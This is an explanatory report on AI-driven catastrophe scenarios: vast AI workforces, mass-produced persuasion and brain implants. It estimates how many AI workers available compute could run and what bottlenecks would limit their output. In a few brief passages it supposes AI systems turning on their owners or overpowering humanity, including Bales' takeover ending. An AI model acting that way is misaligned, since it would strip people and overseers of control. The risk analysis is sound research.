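# How unlimited AI labour, mass-produced persuasion and brain-computer interfaces could lead to catastrophe

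## What the three scenarios claim

Discussion of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Turchin and Denkenberger observed in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that public debate focuses on two extremes, mild harms such as unemployment and a superintelligent machine that wipes people out in pursuit of some arbitrary goal. The three scenarios in this report fall between these extremes. In the first, companies or governments run so many AI systems as workers that human labour stops mattering. In the second, whoever controls AI text generators uses them to persuade people on a scale no human staff could match. The third concerns brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record brain activity for a computer, act on the brain, or both.

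### Three stories

Suppose a software company trains a model that does the work of an accountant, programmer or paralegal as well as a competent person, but no better. The company rents chips and runs 200 million copies, more than the number of people with jobs in the United States. Each copy is an AI worker, meaning a running copy of an AI model that does tasks someone would otherwise pay a person to do. The copies work through the night and soon handle most of the company's management too. Rival firms do the same or go out of business. Wages fall, and the state comes to depend on the company for its tax revenue. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, goes further, arguing that such AIs could overpower humanity by numbers alone.

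Nothing near this size exists. The Japanese technology company NEC has a division staffed only by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own), and its technology chief says there are 70 or 80 of them, according to Ang (2026), in *NEC created a division run by AI agents*. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees by August, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. The company has more than 3,500 employees, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, so the agents put in roughly the hours of 21,000 people. The scenario would require about ten thousand times as much labour.

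The persuasion story begins eight months before an election, when a campaign gives an AI model everything that data brokers hold on each of 50 million voters. The model writes to each voter about their own grievances and answers their objections patiently, at any hour. Members of parliament get hundreds of letters a day, each in a different voice, and the official drafting the bill gets memoranda that look like the work of experts. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein imagines a commercial version in which every website greets you with someone matched to your romantic tastes, who tells you to drink Coca-Cola. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that "persuasion tools" of this general kind could do lasting damage to how a society reasons.

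In the BCI story, a government requires implants, first for prisoners on parole and later for army officers and senior officials. Software decodes the recordings, meaning it infers speech, movement or other mental content from brain activity. When an officer's response to the leader's portrait looks wrong, the same implant delivers stimulation, a small current that changes the activity, until the response looks right. People stop plotting because they can't do it in private. Jack Rafferty has argued that such devices could make a dictatorship permanent. The implants in the story are far more capable than any that exist.

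### Catastrophes and risk factors

All three scenarios need at most human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer. Related terms are used loosely. The blog post *A Medium Scenario* lists definitions of general AI that range from human performance on one benchmark to matching the smartest people. The workforce scenario needs AI from the middle of that range. The persuasion scenario may need only an AI that writes well and holds a conversation.

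A global catastrophe is harm that kills a large share of humanity or destroys the institutions most people depend on. Authors disagree on how large the share must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at harm affecting about 10% of the world's population, not all of whom need die. The policy writer Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a US government assessment that mentions a threshold of 25% dead, or two billion people. The highest of these death tolls is several hundred times the lowest, so people who agree on the facts of a scenario can still disagree on whether it is a catastrophe.

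An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. In 2022 the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, to cover only outcomes that would result in human extinction (GovInfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that such a definition leaves out, for example, a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

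A risk factor is something that makes a catastrophe more likely without itself being one. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term similarly for existential catastrophes.

Mass unemployment alone is best understood as a risk factor, dangerous because it affects a society's ability to handle other problems. It could ruin many lives, and Grey and Segerie count it among the harms that could destabilise whole economies, but they class such harms as recoverable. People out of work can vote, strike, retrain, or tax whoever owns the machines. Current evidence is far from showing mass unemployment. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, and the interviews could not include people who were never hired.

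Ord and Greaves count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it kills no more people than dictatorships usually do. But Greaves points out that an observer just after a global takeover could not be certain it would last, so if the definition depends on how much value humanity actually loses, nobody could yet say whether an existential catastrophe had happened. One solution is to define the catastrophe as a loss of expected value, where each possible future is weighted by its probability. A takeover that will very probably last for ever then qualifies on the day it happens, even if it ends by luck a century later. This makes the BCI scenario easier to assess, because the quantity to estimate is how far implants would lower the chance of recovery.

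Extinction meets every definition but is the hardest outcome to argue for. People live in scattered places under very different conditions, and some could adapt after almost any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask for a separate explanation of why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. None of the three scenarios, as described above, includes such an explanation.

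### What "infinite" means

When people call workers or letters "infinite", they mean that the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, is close to zero. If training a model costs *F* and running one AI worker for a year costs *c*, then *n* workers cost *F + cn*, or *F/n + c* each. As *n* grows, *F/n* becomes negligible and each worker costs about *c*. The claim of "infinite labour" is therefore that *c* is far below a salary and that enough chips exist to make *n* very large.

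Neither half is obvious. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president as saying of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (compute is computing power). But his team works on applied deep learning, where experiments used expensive compute long before agents did, so the remark reveals little about the price of an AI worker. The article also relays a report that Uber's engineers had spent the company's entire 2026 AI budget by April. That could happen even if *c* were very low, because people use a lot of a thing when it gets cheap.

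The claim holds up better for text. A 300-word letter is about 400 tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each letter costs 0.4 cents, and writing one a day to each of 50 million voters would cost about $73 million a year. The same output would take 625,000 human writers, each producing eighty letters a day.

Something stays scarce in each story, and the scarce thing is usually where the argument gets difficult.

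An AI workforce needs chips and electricity, and for physical work it also needs materials and machines. It may also need people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A company could stop reading the output, but it would then know little about what its very large workforce was doing.

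Attention and trust limit mass-produced persuasion. A voter who reads about politics for half an hour a day still has only half an hour if ten thousand campaigns write instead of ten. People who know that letters cost nothing to produce may also stop believing them. This protects them from the campaigns but also harms them, because disinformation can lead people to distrust reliable sources too, as the philosopher Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*.

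The software for brain implants is cheap, but each device requires surgery, so giving implants to a million citizens would take a million operations. The operations also require consent, at least where the law protects it, and a state that ignored consent would still have to find enough surgeons.

### Who acts

Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen AI catastrophe scenarios along two axes, which can also be used to place the three discussed here. The first axis is the AI's power, which they expect to grow over time from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, to "young" AI, which is around or somewhat above human level, and then to mature AI, which has taken over the world. The second is agency, meaning who causes the disaster. People may cause it by error, by malice, or by accepting a small risk for private gain. The AI may cause it through its own faults, or because its aims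 differ from its makers' or match those of malevolent makers. Many agents may cause it together without any of them intending it, as in an arms race. It may also happen without anyone causing it. The second axis is useful because it indicates whom a safeguard has to reach.

The entry on robots replacing humans draws an analogy from ecology, where species are more often threatened by losing their niche to competitors than by being killed directly. Humans would lose their niche if their labour lost its value. A related entry describes an "ascending" economy, an automated market that keeps running without needing people and gradually pushes them out. The paper suggests that such processes could leave humanity an "endangered species" in about a hundred years. Its super-addictive drug is AI-made entertainment combined with technology that modifies the brain. In this scenario, so many people prefer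 the drug to ordinary life that life expectancy and fertility fall. The paper's support for this is thin, consisting of Facebook and social withdrawal in Japan.

The three scenarios do not each fit into a single category. The matches with the first column of the table below are partly inferred, because Turchin and Denkenberger did not have exactly these scenarios in mind.

| Version of the story | Who acts | Closest entry in Turchin and Denkenberger |
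|---|---|---|
| AI workers turn on their owners | An AI with aims of its own | AI gains a decisive advantage without improving itself |
| Owners use AI workers to seize power | Malevolent people with an obedient AI | AI as the "ultimate weapon" of its owner |
| Firms replace staff one job at a time | Many agents | AI-driven unemployment; ascending economy; robots replace humans |
| One state or campaign floods voters with argument | People, by malice | Interference in elections, leading to civil war |
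| A dictatorship reads and stimulates brains | Malevolent people with an obedient AI | Worldwide "computer totalitarianism", without implants |
| Hackers attack implants | People, by malice | A virus that harms brains through neural interfaces |
| People choose endless artificial pleasure | No one | Super-addictive drug |

A safeguard against one version can be useless against another. Training AI workers to obey their owners helps against rebellion, but it does nothing about unemployment and makes a coup by the owners easier.

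The classification defines catastrophe as extinction or the end of civilisation and explicitly excludes technological unemployment, yet its table includes unemployment. It also discusses stable dictatorship, which would not strictly meet the definition. Its dates come from a 2017 survey that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, which now looks far too late. It leaves the probability of each entry to future work, so inclusion in the table is not evidence that something will happen.

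### Several harms at once

The scenarios could also happen together. Sohl-Dickstein warns against treating AI risks as competing scenarios, since many may arrive at once. Bales builds on this with an argument about "polycrisis", a cluster of crises that make each other worse. Bales assumes only that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions.

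The argument has three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms; those harms will interact, so that together they do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone; and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales focuses mostly on how the harms interact, and proposes that some weaken a society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to cyberattacks or new weapons uses up money and staff, much as Covid left British hospitals with little to spare. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the harms, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Bales sees three ways this could lead to an existential catastrophe: a few people or states accumulate extreme power, competing AI systems end up running society with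 nobody in control, or an AI takeover succeeds because society has become too weak to stop it.

The argument depends on whether the interactions make things worse on balance, which Bales does not try to settle. Bales aims to show that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. Bales concedes that harms can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. Institutions can also recover, as British ones did after Covid strained them badly. The early steps of the argument have precedents, but the step from a weakened society to a permanent loss has much less support, and Bales calls all three endings speculative.

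The argument does show that a modest harm can deserve attention as a risk factor. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, by Martin, reaches a similar view by scoring scenarios for plausibility and severity. Martin rates "Decay", which includes unrest from automation and the erosion of shared truth, as highly plausible and of low to moderate severity. Stable totalitarianism gets roughly the reverse. Martin describes the scores as initial intuitions.

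### Four questions for every scenario

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. An impressive demonstration of an AI worker, a chatbot or an implant is evidence only about the start of that path. Four questions separate the steps.

1. Is the capability real? Here measurements of existing systems count for most, and a projection is only as good as the trend behind it.
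2. Does it scale? An AI that changes one volunteer's mind in an experiment may not change a country's, and an implant that helps one patient is not yet a tool for governing millions.
3. What would stop it? Candidates include the scarce inputs above, rivals with the same technology, laws, and plain refusal. The checklist in *Keep The Future Human* adds a useful companion question, whether anyone would benefit from causing the harm, because a safeguard has to hold against those people in particular.
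4. Could the damage be undone? A society can recover from a bad decade of unemployment or a stolen election if people keep the means to reverse it. The worst versions of all three stories are those in which people lose the means as well: their labour no longer gives them leverage, they cannot find out what is true, or they cannot form the wish to resist.

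## How many AI workers the world's computers could run

In the first of the three stories, one company ran 200 million copies of a model. Whether anyone could do that depends on how many chips exist and how much of a chip's time each copy takes. Three estimates, from 2022, 2025 and 2026, put the possible number of AI workers between a few hundred thousand and several billion. They cover different hardware and use different definitions of one worker.

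### Why one training run pays for millions of copies

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To generate one token, a computer performs about two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work out how to change the parameters. The compute used to train a model can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For example, the compute used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could generate about 60 trillion. A person thinks through very roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day, so 60 trillion tokens correspond to 250 million working days, or about a million years of work. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, includes this ratio of training to running compute among five ways to estimate the first population of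 human-level AIs.

Karnofsky's estimate, in the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, has the same structure but assumes a far larger training run. The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain to guess how much compute a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the model and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The training compute could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

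That comparison understates the amount of work, because the copies can run around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so 300 million years of running time contain as many hours as 1.3 billion years of full-time work. The 300 million years are a total, which the owner could use up quickly by running many copies at once or slowly by running fewer. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

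The result moves in direct proportion to either input, as these figures for total running time show:

| | 10¹³ FLOP per second to run | 10¹⁴ to run | 10¹⁵ to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁹ FLOP to train** | 300 million years | 30 million | 3 million |
| **10³⁰ to train** | 3 billion | 300 million | 30 million |
| **10³¹ to train** | 30 billion | 3 billion | 300 million |

If both inputs are off by a factor of ten, the errors can cancel out or multiply into a factor of a hundred. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of the central figure in Cotra's report, which raises the estimated number of copies. His figure for the computation needed for training is also on the low side for that report, which lowers the estimate. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give an even larger population.

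The training figure now looks like the weaker of the two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Karnofsky assumed 2,000 times as much, and at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training runs would take almost five years to reach that level. If a developer reached human-level AI with a run the size of Grok 4's, Karnofsky's division would give about 160,000 years of running time. So if human-level AI arrives sooner and takes less compute to train, its first population would be smaller, at least if it runs only on the computers that trained it. Developers could run more copies than that, because they have other chips and can rent more.

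### Counting tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how many AI workers OpenAI could already deploy. It divided its estimate of the tokens OpenAI's computers produced each day by the number of tokens in a day's work.

For the first number, Epoch AI started with OpenAI's hardware for running models, which was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick) and could perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data gave a similar answer. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and if each averaged 4,000 tokens and other software using the model added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion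 tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible.

The second number is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

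The two divisors disagree because the first assumes that one of the model's tokens achieves as much as one token of human thought. On METR's tasks, the model needed somewhere between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person. A coding agent has to read files that an experienced programmer already knows, and it writes out steps that a person might take without putting them into words. In translation, by contrast, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. There is probably no single ratio of model tokens to human ones, so the same computers amount to a large workforce for one job and a much smaller one for another.

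Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The METR divisor seems the better guide because it measures finished work, though it covers only software tasks.

These figures also allow a check on Karnofsky's other input. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day, a GPT-5 worker uses roughly 3 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The guess of 10¹⁴ lies towards the top of that range, so it has held up rather well for a number that came from thinking about brains. (GPT-5 couldn't do everything a remote worker does, and a model that could might cost more to run.)

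### Counting chips

The third estimate covers new hardware worldwide. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and multiply by the number of agents each can run at once.

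Engineers can measure that last quantity. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark for this. According to its *All articles*, the benchmark replays the recorded work of real coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once while still meeting speed targets.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the world's computers could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Running all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million employees on 40-hour weeks. By comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, or about one for every person alive.

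These figures are upper limits, because they are calculated as if every chip ran agents day and night. Developers also need chips for training and experiments, and Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay some of the hardware. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share here would leave 7 to 34 million frontier agents, working as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees.

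A single company would have far fewer. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If one developer held 10% of the new chips and used 44% of them to run models, the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, it could run 1.5 to 7.5 million frontier agents. To run its 200 million copies on a frontier model, the company in the story would need more than all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. It would need only about a tenth of those chips if DeepSeek V4 Pro were good enough for the job.

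The 2026 estimate also counts hours worked, whereas the 2025 estimate was meant to count finished work. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person all morning, or spend all night on a problem without making progress.

### How much of people's work they can do

Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) designed the *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much paid work AI agents can do. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to complete. The score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was published. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

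In thirteen months, the best agents went from succeeding on one project in forty to succeeding on two in five. People can no longer object to the workforce scenario on the grounds that AI fails at nearly all real work. But the score doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, because a freelance project has a brief and a deliverable, while an employee often has to find out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and deal with colleagues. Someone also has to check the agents' work to find out which projects succeeded.

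AI models do less well on tests closer to ordinary employment. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Epoch AI also has a benchmark for whether models can automate AI research, and Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the short answer in October was "not yet". Even so, in a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor.

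Running more copies does little to fix this shortfall, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. There is also a trade-off between quality and numbers, because better models tend to need more hardware per copy. Stewart gives a range of 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that scored 41.3%. If the newer version needs about as much hardware, the chips shipped through 2027 could supply the hours of roughly 125 to 250 million full-time employees who work at its level. The figures in the billions are for models that need less hardware. How long the trade-off lasts depends on how fast the hardware needed for a given level of ability shrinks.

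### Falling prices and growing capacity

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to about fivefold a year two years later.

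Other measurements show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a five- to tenfold fall each year for frontier models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts posted prices for model quality and finds that they fall by only about half each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell. All of these results depend on benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the annual rate of change shifted by two thirds.

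Roodman and Bye's finding is compatible with Zhu's, because the price of last year's performance can fall sharply while customers move to models that run for longer on each task and cost as much as before. Which price matters for the workforce scenario depends on the job. Once a model can do a competent paralegal's work, a firm that needs nothing better can wait for that model to become cheap. But a firm whose rivals use the best available model may have to keep paying for whichever model is best.

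At today's prices, frontier agents aren't obviously cheap by the hour. Li and Bye calculate that selling 20% of their projected capacity at current rates would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over the agents in their estimate, that is $18,000 to $190,000 a year for each full-time equivalent, which overlaps with ordinary salaries. Agents save money by working faster than people. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of a software engineer's debugging work cost $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10 on tasks within its ability.

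The computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Agents depend heavily on both. If OpenAI's 7 million AI workers of 2025 grew 4.6-fold a year, there would be 32 million after one year and about 150 million after two, not counting any improvement in the models.

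Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is rising much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that continues, chip owners can charge well above the running cost, and an AI worker stays fairly expensive. Li and Bye think a glut is also possible, if the supply of chips grows faster than the useful work for them. Owners of idle chips might then rent them out for little more than the price of the electricity.

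## What limits the output of a very large AI workforce

Even if chips become so plentiful that a company can run as many AI workers as it likes, its output still depends on everything else that goes into the work. A drug company with a million AI chemists can propose far more molecules, but it has the same laboratories to test them in and the same patients for its trials. How much the chemists add depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for laboratories, which economists model with a standard formula.

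### A production function with a ceiling

The constant-elasticity production function is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output per year, L is labour, and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and other equipment. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. The exponent r, which is at most 1, describes how easily one can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower r is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r.

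K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. If a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and K stays at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks as L grows because the exponent is negative. It is 0.25 when L is a thousand and 0.06 when L is a million. As L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero, leaving only the capital term of 0.5 inside the brackets. The outer exponent is 1/(−0.2) = −5, so output approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32 times today's level.

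When r is above zero, L^r grows without limit as L increases, and so does output. When r is exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limiting form, K^a × L^(1−a), which also grows without limit. The table gives output as a multiple of today's, with a = 0.5 and capital fixed.

| Labour compared with today | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
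| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

A ceiling may not prevent very rapid progress. If Y is the speed of research, a ceiling of 32 still allows a year of progress every eleven days. The ceiling also applies only while capital stays fixed, and AI workers could help build more capital.

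### Is compute the bottleneck in AI research?

The ceiling matters most in AI research, where faster progress produces better AI researchers. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop of this kind that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the production function to this case, with L as the thinking that goes into research, K as compute and Y as the pace of software progress. At r = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about 30-fold on today's chips.

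Epoch AI has argued that the ceiling may be lower still, because researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and these take compute. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it looked at other industries, where labour and capital often complement each other. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, or r of about −0.4. Forethought estimates that this would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed. Progress would then slow, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments.

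Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to an intelligence explosion. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would get smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods put r closer to zero, perhaps because firms find ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AIs might make such changes in a laboratory within days.

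Limited compute may also constrain research less than it seems to. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these need more compute as models grow. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell. This is a good reply, but total compute grew enormously over the same decade, and it would not grow during an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

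Forethought concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings it finds implausibly low. This is a judgement about what researchers could do with unlimited help, which nobody has had. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of an intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute as compute got cheaper relative to salaries. They got 2.58, which means r is about 0.6 and there is no ceiling. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got about zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data are too limited to show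 which is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm used a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which makes the second result especially shaky.

Choosing better experiments could partly make up for scarce compute. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts on this skill and finds that the AI models are improving faster than was assumed in one well-known forecasting model. With the new estimate, better research judgement alone keeps progress accelerating in 88% of that model's simulations, up from 51%. The forecast is not yet very firm, since changing one input moves it this much.

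Even without a ceiling, progress slows if ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of this balance for three subfields of AI. A value above one means progress keeps speeding up once AI does all the research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below one.

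If the central estimates used by Chan and colleagues hold and nothing else gets in the way, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Software improvements initially double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. However, the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

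### Why a million researchers can't all work at once

The economist Phil Trammell argues that research can use only so many workers at a time, whereas in the production function every extra worker adds something, even if very little. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

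AI research also has steps that must happen in sequence. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run finish sooner. Large groups also duplicate work. Making the same discovery twice adds nothing, so a million researchers need a million different useful tasks and a way to combine the results. Finding different work is harder for copies of one model because they share blind spots. In Trammell's example, quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

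Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for the tools that divide up research, coordinate it and put the results together. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them. This gives three cases:

1. The tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows. The usual models then apply, and an explosion happens if they predict one.
2. The tools improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general. Growth still explodes, but it takes longer.
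3. The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. AI copies may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly. The argument is mostly about timing, and Trammell thinks automated research "will still probably produce a technological explosion".

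Before research is fully automated, people are a bottleneck too. According to the economist Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If AI does 80% of a project instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, the project goes five times as fast, and improving the AI at its 80% would not speed it up further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise finds that growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

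### Robots, energy and time

An AI worker can write instructions for building a house but needs a person or a robot to build it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but it started very small, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

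The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, the world could make about 500,000 of these robots a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

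At a steady 10 million a year, making a billion humanoids would take a century. If output doubled every year from that level, making them would take just under seven years. So robots could eventually replace most manual labour, but not in the months that an intelligence explosion might take. These forecasts assume that humans run the factories. Capable robots could help to build more robots, which would shorten the later stages more than the first.

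Energy is a looser limit at first. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips could run about 7 million AI workers in 2025. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, each worker uses about 100 watts. A billion such workers would need roughly 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the electricity the United States uses. Newer chips do more work per watt, but power stations and grid connections take years to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also name power and capital as possible limits on the growth of compute.

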